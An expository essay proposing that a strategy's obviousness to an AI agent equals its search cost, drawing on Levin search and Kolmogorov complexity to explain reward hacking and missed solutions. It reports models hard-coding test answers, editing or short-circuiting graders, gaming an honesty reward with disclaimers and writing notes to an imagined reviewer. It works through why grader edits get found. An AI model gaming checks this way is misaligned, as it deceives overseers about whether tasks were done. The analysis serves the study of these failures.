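# Obviousness as Search Cost Under an Agent's Prior

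## The question and the ideas it needs

Search cost measures how obvious a strategy is to a particular agent. It combines how improbable the strategy is, given what the agent already knows, with how long one attempt at it takes. The idea grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin on machines that solve problems by trying out programs. It bears on why AI systems that learn by maximising a score find loopholes their designers never considered, yet miss alternatives any person would see.

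In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discarded three days of a training run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, describes another case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). OpenAI built a reward to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" persona. Outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher, so the models learned to mention them.

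Sometimes people welcome the surprise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from machine learning. One is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. Go players learn from an early age to play that type of move on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

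The misses are just as odd. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the computer environments where language models carried out tasks. In AppWorld, a collection of everyday digital chores, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.54% of runs by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which used the command in 0.53%. The researchers had a second language model read the reasoning from runs that passed over a solution, and it found no case where the solution was rejected out of suspicion. In most of these runs the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

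In an even simpler example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and must choose whether to drive or walk. Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type in *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of such brainteasers. *BrainBench* suggests that because walking is usually the sensible answer for nearby destinations, this common pattern overrides the model's knowledge that a car wash needs a car. A model can therefore be capable of giving the right answer but unlikely to do so. People do something similar, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) summarises it as persisting with a learned solution when a better one is available.

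Both halves of the puzzle can appear in one agent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a small grid called Boat Race, where stepping on arrow tiles earns reward and the designer wants the agent to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one tile and back off it, and noted the oscillation in its written reasoning. It averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the circuit and averaged 24.07. The loop was therefore a poor choice even by the score the agent could see. The prompt did not state the goal, which partly excuses the failure, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the same prompt.

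One proposal is to treat obviousness as a relation between a strategy and a searcher, rather than as a property of the strategy alone. It measures obviousness by search cost, which is roughly the time an attempt takes divided by the probability the searcher gives to the strategy beforehand. A loophole can then have a low search cost for a program and a high one for the people who designed its task, while the reverse can be true of a common-sense strategy.

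There is direct evidence that finding a loophole depends on the searcher. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a version of the word game Wordle with a deliberate loophole that let the player look up the hidden solution. Three models found it, often only after several games, and two others never used it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which draws on about 750 coding problems and 26 types of loophole, reports a related difference. Models of the GPT-OSS family carried cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

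The theoretical case starts from tasks where somebody can check an answer. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the example of writing code that must pass a given set of unit tests. An agent that listed every possible program and tested each would eventually succeed, so the difficulty is how long the search takes. They argue that experience is valuable because it shortens the search. They assume that the checker is right, but the argument for measuring difficulty as search time does not need that assumption. If the checker also accepts a cheat, the same search will reach the cheat, in a time that depends on the same two quantities.

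### Strategies, rewards and priors

A *strategy* is any program, policy or output that an agent could use on a task. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to a prompt.

A *reward* is a number that scores an attempt. On coding tasks it usually comes from a *checker*, a program that runs the submitted code against tests. In *SimHack*, for example, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave half a point for code that compiled and three points for code that passed either the full tests or a weaker check that they had left open to abuse. Designers want something they can describe in words, such as a working program, but they can only reward what they can measure. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the training company Prime Intellect attributes reward hacking to this gap between what designers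 want and what they can measure.

An *exploit* is a strategy that earns the reward without doing what the designer intended. Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean learning an exploit. More formally, Skalse and colleagues call a reward function hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning the designer's real objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this definition.

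An "exploit" need not be intentional. EleutherAI trained a model on worked examples of cheating and then searched its reasoning for words like "bypass" and "cheat". At one early point in training, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits (62.5%) contained no such words. In those cases, the model had written code that happened to fool the checker, without meaning to cheat.

Some disappointing results are failures of exploration rather than exploits. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a toy agent on a grid with a modest reward in a nearby pit and a larger one at a more distant goal. The agent ended in the pit in all ten runs, because falling in ended the episode before it could discover the goal. The reward function was fine, since an optimal agent with the same rewards would have walked to the goal. The Boat Race loop was partly an exploit and partly a failure of exploration, because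 it collected reward without doing laps and also earned less than laps would have.

The *prior* is the probability an agent assigns to each strategy before it searches. For a language model about to be trained further, the starting policy serves as the prior. If we sample many responses to a prompt, the share that uses a given strategy estimates that strategy's prior probability.

### Why a probability is also a number of bits

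Much of the theory measures strategies in bits, so it helps to see why a probability can serve as a length. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely strategies. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out, because each answer halves the number that remain. Each strategy has probability 1/8, or 2⁻³. With 2ᵏ equally likely strategies it takes k answers, each strategy has probability p = 2⁻ᵏ, and solving for k gives

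k = −log₂ p.

When strategies have unequal probabilities, we can give the likelier ones shorter names. For example, four strategies with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be named 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each name has exactly −log₂ p digits, and none is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a name stops. By Kraft's inequality, a code of this kind with lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on exists whenever the sum of the terms 2^(−ℓ) is at most 1. If we round each −log₂ p up to a whole number ℓ, every term 2^(−ℓ) is at most p. The probabilities sum to at most 1, so the terms do too, and the code exists. Rounding adds less than one bit to each name.

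We can also go from a code to probabilities. If we choose each binary digit by tossing a fair coin, the chance of spelling out a particular name of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). So if a strategy takes ten bits to specify, the agent would produce it about once in 1,024 tries, and each further bit halves the chance.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant, and no program can compute it for every object. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on who is searching, so a measure of obviousness must also include the agent's prior.

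### How a network learns from attempts

A neural network stores numbers called parameters, often billions of them, rather than a list of strategies with their probabilities. Together, the parameters determine the probability of every response. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to adjust them, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect a measure of error, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times.

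In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from the rewards of its own attempts. The agent samples responses to a prompt, a checker scores them, and a gradient step makes the better ones more probable. "Better" needs a definition, because a reward of 1 might be an achievement on a hard problem and routine on an easy one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. It takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and only one of eight attempts passes. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing attempt scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update then pushes the model towards the passing attempt and, more weakly, away from each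 failure. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Prime Intellect estimates that each attempt provides about one bit of information, which is whether it did better or worse than the group.

GRPO treats a pass the same whether it came from a correct program or a cheat, because it uses only the reward values. A cheat that never appears among the samples is not directly reinforced, however high its reward would have been. It may still be reinforced indirectly, because all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on one prompt changes behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues had to include this spillover in their simulator of how cheating spreads.

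### A coding task with three ways to pass

The following example illustrates the proposal with invented numbers. An agent has to write a function. It can see a few test cases with their correct answers. The grader, an ordinary file on the same computer, runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. The agent has three strategies that pass.

| Strategy | Prior probability | Bits | Time for one attempt |
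|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the visible test answers | 2⁻⁶ (1 in 64) | 6 | 10 units |
| Edit the grader | 2⁻¹² (1 in 4,096) | 12 | 5 units |
| Solve the problem | 2⁻¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) | 10 | 200 units |

Hard-coding means writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. Editing the grader means changing the file so that it reports success whatever the function does. Both are exploits. The three strategies together make up about 1.7% of the prior, and attempts that fail make up the rest.

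The numbers in the table are made up, but real agents have used these strategies. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put commercial coding agents in a directory where they could read and edit both the test cases and the testing script. On 145 well-posed problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once and Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, or roughly 7 and 6 bits. Google's Gemini CLI altered the testing procedure once. These agents are finished products, not starting policies, so their figures resemble the table's only in scale.

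In the same experiment, Codex hard-coded four times on nine further problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. An agent's prior depends on the task, and it can shift a great deal when an honest solution won't pass the tests. A single attempt can also combine hard-coding with legitimate work. On the well-posed problems, Claude Code hard-coded only a small subset of the tests, and in many cases it went on to attempt a legitimate solution.

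### What the example can be asked

Search cost most directly addresses the question of which of the three strategies the agent finds first. The answer depends on both the priors and the times. Experiments can test versions of this question, for instance by planting errors in a checker and recording which ones a model comes to exploit, as several studies in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) did.

How early an agent finds a strategy doesn't determine how soon it comes to rely on it. An agent may find hard-coding early but use it only occasionally, or find grader editing late and switch to it within a few training steps. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. They found that a model with a higher initial rate of cheating sometimes took substantially longer to reach onset. The timing also depended on the order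 of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the learning rate.

It is also unclear whether a trained network searches in the relevant sense. The theory of Solomonoff and Levin describes a procedure that runs separate candidate programs and stops when one passes. Sampling eight attempts from a language model and keeping the best resembles this fairly closely. Gradient descent resembles it much less, because each step adjusts billions of shared parameters and can make an exploit more probable before the model has ever tried it.

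## How many bits a strategy costs, given what the agent knows

The bits in the coding example came from invented probabilities. For a real agent, the length of a strategy could mean the length of the shortest program that produces it, or its length in a code built from the agent's probabilities. These lengths can differ greatly. Most of the theory uses the shortest program, but a forecast about a particular agent has to use the code built from that agent's probabilities.

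### The shortest program and the agent's own code

Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity ignores what a searcher already knows. The conditional version lets the program read that knowledge free of charge. Let s be a strategy, and let x be whatever the agent has in front of it, such as the prompt and the files in its directory. The *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* of s given x is

K(s|x) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = s }.

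Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. The minimum is over all programs that output s when given x as input. Describing an object given itself takes practically no bits, as *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) points out, because a tiny program can copy its input to its output. If x contains most of s, the program only has to supply the rest.

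The definition depends on U only up to a constant, as with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why using Java and LISP. A compiler written in LISP that translates Java lets any Java program run in LISP, so an object's complexity in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse. This result is the *invariance theorem*, and its constant depends on the languages but not on the object. *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (2011) states that the theorem also holds for conditional complexity, with a constant that does not depend on x either.

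A constant is negligible for very long objects, but it can make the measure useless for strategies of 6 or 12 bits, since a compiler can easily take thousands. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that a statement such as K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". Tom Sterkenburg goes further in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), writing that if we pick the object first and the two machines afterwards, the difference can be "literally anything". Like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K(s|x) is also uncomputable. We can keep finding shorter programs, but we have no general way to tell when we have reached the shortest.

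Alternatively, we can start from the agent. If π(s|x) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to strategy s when it sees x, then the length of s in the agent's own code is −log₂ π(s|x). This is the agent's *conditional description length* for the strategy. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so we can measure the bits of a particular response by adding up the bits of its tokens. If many different responses could carry out the strategy, we can sample responses and count how many use it. For example, if 16 of 1,024 samples use it, we estimate 6 bits. The drawback is that the result applies only to one agent, with one prompt, at one moment in its training.

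An inequality connects the two lengths. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a paper about how learners extend a response from one stimulus to another, derives it for stimuli and responses. For strategies it reads, up to a constant,

K(s|x) ≤ K(π) − log₂ π(s|x).

One way to specify s is to describe the whole policy and then give the codeword it assigns to s. For a large language model, K(π) may be enormous, so the inequality allows s to have a description from scratch that is much longer than its codeword. For example, a complicated but familiar program might take 2 bits to specify under the model's policy but many thousands to describe from scratch.

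A strategy can also have a short program but a tiny probability under an agent's policy. For example, someone who believes that a coin is fair gives probability 2^(−1,000,000) to a million heads in a row, yet a very short program prints that sequence. We can bound how often the agent will produce such a strategy. Suppose the shortest program for s is more than c bits shorter than the agent's code for s, so that π(s|x) is less than 2^(−c) times 2^(−K(s|x)). If no program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality applies, and the terms 2^(−K(s|x)) sum to at most 1. All such strategies together therefore have probability below 2^(−c). With c = 20, the agent produces one less than once in a million attempts. Watching the agent is therefore a very poor way to learn about the simple strategies it overlooks, even if there are many.

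### Putting the grader in view

In the coding example, editing the grader was the least likely of the three strategies, at 12 bits. Suppose the directory also contains a file that mentions the grader and explains how to change and rerun it, and that this lowers the figure to 3 bits.

| Strategy | Bits without the file | Bits with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the visible test answers | 6 | 6.2 |
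| Solve the problem | 10 | 10.2 |
| Edit the grader | 12 | 3 |

Editing goes from last place to first, and its probability rises 512-fold, from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 8. The table is based on the assumption that all other probabilities shrink in proportion to compensate, which adds about 0.2 bits to each of the other strategies and doesn't change their order.

Conditional complexity explains how one file could save so many bits. A program for the edit has to include the grader's location and the commands that change the grader, unless x contains the file. The program can then copy these details from x and only has to specify where they are. If the file lists eight commands, specifying one of them takes 3 bits.

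A real agent may fail to use information that a short program could use. The solution command that Engländer and colleagues planted had a conditional complexity close to zero, yet gpt-oss-120b's usage rate of 0.53% corresponds to a code length of about 7.6 bits for that model. Adding information to x can never raise K(s|x) by more than a constant, because a program can ignore what it doesn't need. The agent's own code length has no such bound, because the agent must have learned to use that kind of information.

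### The designer's prior and the agent's

Suppose that the designer of the coding task considers the grader edit a 20-bit strategy, while the agent's prior gives it 12 bits. If attempts are independent and each uses a strategy with probability p, the first use comes after 1/p attempts on average. The designer therefore expects the first grader edit after 1,048,576 attempts, but the agent makes it after an average of 4,096. That is 2^(20−12) = 256 times sooner, assuming that all attempts take equally long and the prior doesn't change.

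A risk assessment based on the designer's estimate will be far too low. In a run of 100,000 attempts, the designer estimates a 9% chance of at least one edit, but the agent will produce about 24.

A designer could arrive at 20 bits by asking how long a person would take to think of the edit, but this substitutes the designer's prior for the agent's. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) discuss a similar substitution in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They treat interestingness as a relation between an object and a learner's current state, and they doubt that a human sense of what is worth learning next will suit a machine, because humans and current AI systems have "vastly different learning architectures and existing knowledge bases". This seems at least as good a reason to distrust a person's sense of what is obvious to a machine.

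The same arithmetic applies to missed alternatives. Suppose a designer assigns a common-sense approach 3 bits and expects to see it within about 8 attempts. If the approach is 11 bits under the agent's prior, the average wait is 2,048 attempts, and the chance that it never appears in the first 500 is 78%. The designer may well conclude that the agent is incapable of it. Anyone who expected gpt-oss-120b to use the planted solution in half of its runs would have overestimated the rate by a factor of 94.

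How much a gap matters depends on how many attempts the agent gets. The average accuracy of 40% on *BrainBench* questions of the car-wash type corresponds to only 1.3 bits for the right answer. That is negligible in a long search, but someone who asks only once will get a wrong answer more often than not.

### Many ways to do the same thing

So far each strategy has had a single length, but there are usually many ways to carry one out. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, illustrates why this matters with a story about her husband Ray and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov on a back porch. Each puts a long string of bits on the table and searches for programs that print it. In ten seconds Kolmogorov finds one program of 100 bits for his string. Solomonoff finds 2⁵⁰ programs for his, each of 110 bits. Kolmogorov thinks that his own string is the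 less random one, since its program is shorter. But if we generate programs by tossing coins, a particular 100-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while Solomonoff's programs together have probability

2⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰.

Going by the programs they have found, his string is 2⁴⁰ times as probable, or about a trillion times.

Let m(s) be the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print s. By Levin's *coding theorem*, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lays out, −log₂ m(s) equals K(s) up to a constant. So Solomonoff's string must also have a single program of about 60 bits, plus that constant. The sums for all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁶⁰ strings can have a sum of 2⁻⁶⁰ or more. A program can run every possible program in parallel, list each string when its sum reaches 2⁻⁶⁰, and print the string at a given position in the list. Specifying that position takes about 60 bits.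 Vitányi (2012) showed in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the version of the theorem for K(s|x) fails under the classic definition of conditional probability but holds under another definition of m(s|x).

That 60-bit program would take extremely long to run, and the two men searched for only ten seconds. In practice, many descriptions of medium length can together make something easy to find, even though nobody will ever find its shortest description.

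To get a strategy's probability under an agent's policy, we add up the probabilities of the specific ways to carry it out. "Edit the grader" covers deleting a test, overwriting the file, making it exit early and many other edits. If there are 256 such edits and each costs the agent 20 bits, the strategy has probability 2⁸ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹² and costs 12 bits. The designer can also go wrong by a factor of 256 here, by judging the probability of one edit perfectly for this agent and forgetting the other 255.

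Optimization power also adds up probabilities and is easy to confuse with this measure. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) defines it as −log₂ of the share of possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one achieved, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. In the original coding example, if the preference is for reward and the prior is the measure over outcomes, all three strategies get the same figure because each earns the full reward. Their combined probability is 69/4,096, which gives 5.9 bits. Optimization power measures how small a target the agent hit, but because it pools the three strategies, it doesn't show that hard-coding is 64 times as likely as editing the grader.

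Yudkowsky observes that a solution can be obvious to a human and very hard for a chimpanzee to find, and that people give little credit for such solutions because they reach them without apparent effort. He takes this as a reason not to base a measure of intelligence on what impresses humans. Search cost describes the difference in how hard the solution is for the human and the chimpanzee to find.

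### Do people find short rules easier?

If bits capture something about obviousness, people should find rules with short descriptions easier to learn. Jacob Feldman (2000) tested this in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, using drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four binary features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A logical rule defined which amoebas belonged to a "species". Participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba. The study used 41 types of rule in six families, and each of the 215 participants worked on one family.

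He measured a rule by the number of feature mentions in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" reduces to "large", which has length 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so it has length 4. Accuracy fell as the shortest formula grew. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples". Formula length and this labelling effect together accounted for 50% of the variance, which is impressive for such a simple measure. In a commentary, *The logic of human learning*, Nick Chater (2000) called the result important but noted how restricted its domain was.

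Language models show a similar tendency. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld gave models 20 examples of an invented word, "bnik", that stood for a numerical rule such as "between 5 and 10". The average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B fell from 90% on rules with one operator to 74% on rules with five. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 followed the simple rule when its examples fitted both a simple and a complex one. Both studies used old models and small logical puzzles. Even if people and models both preferred short rules, they would still differ greatly on real tasks, where much of the prior comes from experience.

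Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) provide a richer test in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. They analysed how 389 people learned 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. For each rule, people had 11 trials in which they saw an input list, typed a guess at the output and then saw the answer. Nearly everyone learned "repeat each element twice" within three examples. About half never learned "return the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements". Average accuracy per rule ranged from 4% to 87%.

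The researchers then compared people with search programs. One of these, Enumerate, tried candidate rules roughly from shortest to longest. It took more than a million steps per trial and still did no better than people at the 25th percentile. Another, Fleet, made random changes to its best guess so far. It matched people with 500,000 steps per trial but did much worse than they did with 5,000. The researchers' own model, MPL, also had instructions for revising programs, such as "store all the examples" and "merge similar rules into one general rule". With 5,000 steps it still learned rules at 84% or more of its earlier rate, and even with 20 steps it stayed within the human range. People took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer. Rule and colleagues estimate that people may get only 30 to 60 steps if each step of thought takes half a second to a second.

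Fleet could express every rule that MPL could, but MPL had shorter descriptions for some of them. Those descriptions used the examples, much as a program for K(s|x) uses x. The awkward rule with the number 4 takes just two instructions, one to store the examples and one to merge them, yet people find it hard. MPL accounted for this only because it penalised the length of the finished program as well as the length of the instructions that produce it. Versions with just one of these penalties did far worse. So the length of the shortest instructions for a rule does not by itself determine how hard people find it. The researchers also chose MPL's instructions to suit lists, and where it lacked a suitable one, it failed on rules that most people manage, such as reversing a list.

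### Who chooses the language?

One objection is that we can make any strategy easy by supplying the right instructions, which is how rules became easy for MPL. If a single binary digit means "edit the grader", even that outlandish exploit is one bit long. The invariance theorem doesn't answer the objection, because its constant is much larger than the bit counts being compared. We can't appeal to a neutral language either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that it is hard to justify treating any one computer as the most basic.

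When we measure how obvious a strategy is to a particular agent, the agent's policy fixes the probabilities, and these fix the code lengths, so we don't get to choose them. Renaming a strategy doesn't change how often the agent produces it. We still have to decide what counts as one strategy, and this affects the result, since "edit the grader" takes fewer bits than "delete the third test in the grader". But anyone can inspect that choice, and it applies equally to every agent being compared.

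This reply can make the explanation circular, though. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so we can say that any predictor favors some kind of simplicity. The same is true of policies. If we count how often an agent edits the grader, convert that frequency to 12 bits, and then say that edits are rare because they take 12 bits to describe, we have only restated the frequency in other units.

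Bit counts begin to explain behaviour when we derive them independently of that behaviour. Feldman worked out his formula lengths from logic alone, and they predicted which rules people would find hard. With a language model, we can measure the starting policy and then forecast which exploits will appear in training, and in what order. The forecast is worth having because it can fail. It would not explain why this agent gives the edit 12 bits when its designer gave it 20. To explain that, we would have to look at what the agent learned before the search began.

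## Levin search and the time each attempt takes

Solving the coding problem is 10 bits and editing the grader is 12, so solving the problem is more obvious to the agent if only bits count. But an honest attempt takes 200 units of time and an edit takes 5, so a searcher could make 40 edits in the time of one honest attempt. *Levin search* accounts for both bits and time by giving each program running time in proportion to its prior probability.

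### The procedure and its bound

The search needs a prior P over programs and a checker that can test any output. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small time limit t.
2. Run each program p for at most t·P(p), including the time it takes to check the output.
3. Stop if the checker accepts an output.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

With t = 1,024, for example, a program with probability 1/64 gets 16 units and one with probability 1/1,024 gets one. A program that would run forever can't stall the search, because it gets cut off like any other. There may be infinitely many programs, but only those with probability of at least 1/t get even one unit, and there are at most t of these.

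Ray Solomonoff (1979), in *LevinSearch79*, a set of working notes, shows how long this takes. Suppose that one attempt at a successful strategy takes time T, including the check, and that the strategy has prior probability P. A round with limit t takes at most the sum of t·P(p) over all programs. The probabilities sum to at most 1, so the round takes at most t. The successful strategy gets t·P units, which is enough once t reaches T/P. If one of the limits is exactly T/P, that round takes at most T/P. The earlier rounds had limits of a half, a quarter, an eighth of this and so on, so together they take less than another T/P. The whole search therefore takes less than

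2T/P.

Solomonoff gives this as the general bound, but doubling the time limit can exceed it. If one limit falls just short of T/P, the next is almost 2T/P, and the total can approach 4T/P. The excess hardly matters for most purposes, since the probabilities may be thousands of times smaller than 1. We can also run all the programs side by side, giving each its share of the processor. This finishes within T/P but uses far more memory.

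If a program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), the search time T/P becomes 2^L·T. Leonid Levin's form of the result is C·2^L·T, where the constant C accounts for the reference computer running the successful program more slowly than a machine built to run it directly.

Here is the search applied to the coding example, starting with a limit of 10 units. The last two rows assume that the checker has rejected the strategies above them.

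| Strategy | T/P | log₂(T/P) | Limit at which an attempt finishes | Most time the search can have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the visible test answers | 640 | 9.3 | 640 | 1,270 |
| Edit the grader | 20,480 | 14.3 | 20,480 | 40,950 |
| Solve the problem | 204,800 | 17.6 | 327,680 | 655,350 |

Editing the grader now comes before the honest solution, even though its description is two bits longer. The extra bits make it four times less likely, but each attempt is 40 times faster, so finding it takes a tenth of the time. The last row also shows the overshoot. At a limit of 163,840, the honest solution gets only 160 of the 200 units it needs, so the search has to run another round to find it.

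Levin expresses the same trade-off in bits. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, defines the time-refined complexity of a solution w, given a problem x, as

Kt(w|x) = min { |p| + log₂ T : U(p, x) = w in time T }.

The minimum is over programs p, and T again includes the check. Doubling the running time increases |p| + log₂ T by one, as does adding one bit to the program. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because we only need to run a limited number of programs for a limited time to find out whether it is below a given value. For an agent with its own prior, we replace |p| by −log₂ P, and the sum becomes log₂(T/P), the third column of the table.

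Levin search goes through candidates in order of Kt rather than their own length. Levin points out that a shorter proof may be much harder to find than a longer one. He also likes that Kt applies to single problems. With it, we can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas ordinary complexity theory deals with theorems in general.

The time needed to check each attempt can change which strategy the search finds first. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), observes that Levin search automatically penalises results that are hard to test. If slower tests add 100 units to every attempt in the coding example, hard-coding takes 7,040 units, solving the problem 307,200 and editing the grader 430,080. The search then finds the honest solution before the edit, as it does whenever the tests add more than 60 units. But an edit that makes the grader exit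 early would skip the slow tests and still take 20,480. A designer who adds thorough tests may thus make most edits less attractive without lengthening the search for the most damaging one.

### Levin's theorem and Solomonoff's jumps

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) studies tasks in which we are given x and must find some y that passes a quick test. Most of this very short paper shows that six such problems are universal, meaning that every other problem of the type reduces to each of them. This result was one of the origins of the theory of NP-completeness. A second theorem says that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term, but the paper doesn't describe the algorithm.

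Levin recalls that his teacher Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and cared more about the reductions, but agreed to let him include it. Levin had delayed publishing because he hoped to reduce his problems to something more popular. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could.

Ray Solomonoff reached the same quantity with a different aim. He wanted to build a machine that learned to solve problems, and he needed to know how long each problem would take. In a 1997 recollection that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he says he had used T/P as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, but had no proof that any search could achieve it. He named the quantity "Conceptual Jump Size", by analogy with human problem solving.

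He argues for searching in this order in a 1986 paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. A gambling house offers several independent bets with the same big prize. Bet i wins with probability pᵢ and costs dᵢ dollars, and we can place each bet only once. We spend the least on average before winning if we take the bets in order of pᵢ/dᵢ, highest first. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, while another costs $2 and wins a quarter of the time. If we start with the $10 bet, we spend $10 and, half the time, another $2, for an average of $11. Starting with the $2 bet lowers the average to $9.50, because we spend $2 and need the $10 bet only 75% of the time.

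The general proof compares two neighbouring bets. Placing a before b costs dₐ + (1 − pₐ)d_b on average, and the reverse order costs d_b + (1 − p_b)dₐ. Placing a first is cheaper exactly when pₐ/dₐ is greater than p_b/d_b. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore saves money. If we replace dollars with time, the rule is to try the candidate with the lowest T/P first.

The theorem requires p to be the chance that a candidate will *succeed*, but the prior in the coding example is the chance that the agent will *produce* a strategy. Solomonoff meant his machine's distribution to serve as both, but a language model may often produce strategies that don't work and rarely produce ones that do. We can still use T/P to estimate roughly when Levin search with that prior would reach a strategy, but we can no longer conclude from the theorem that this is a sensible order in which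 to search.

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010), Solomonoff explains that he wanted a trainer who gives the machine a series of problems to use T/P to judge whether the next one is within reach. T/P "tells us how hard a problem is for a particular machine", and it changes as the machine learns. This appears to be the earliest close match to the proposal that obviousness is search cost.

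Solomonoff calls T/P an upper bound because the machine may find a better, faster solution than the one its trainer knows. He had improvements in mind, but the faster solution can also be an exploit. A trainer who knows only the honest solution to the coding task would calculate a jump of 204,800 units, but the search would end within 1,270 units by finding hard-coded answers.

### How hard is a task?

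José Hernández-Orallo, whose field is the measurement of abilities in people, animals and machines, uses the same quantity to define the difficulty of a whole task. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, scores a policy by its expected result on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy is acceptable if this is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the *tolerance*. In the basic version, the difficulty of the task is the smallest value of

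L(π) + log₂ S(π)

among acceptable policies π. L is the policy's length in bits and S is the expected number of computational steps it takes in a trial.

The tolerance can decide what sort of policy counts as a solution. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a subject sees two panels with between 1 and 16 dots each and must choose the panel with fewer. Researchers have given similar tasks to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, and they often treat 80% correct as success. The dots vary in size so that subjects can't rely on a panel's overall darkness. Hernández-Orallo tried a policy that estimates overall darkness anyway. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. With 100 points per panel it scored 0.8675, with 50 it scored 0.8495, and with 10 it scored 0.746.

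At a tolerance of 0.2, the 50-point policy is acceptable, so the task is at most as difficult as that policy is to find. At a tolerance of 0.1, even the 100-point policy fails. If the experimenter wanted to test whether the subject can compare numbers, such a policy is an exploit, and the tolerance determines whether it works.

Many tasks also involve chance, so one good trial doesn't show that a policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials needed as

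B = z²σ² / (R + ε − r*)².

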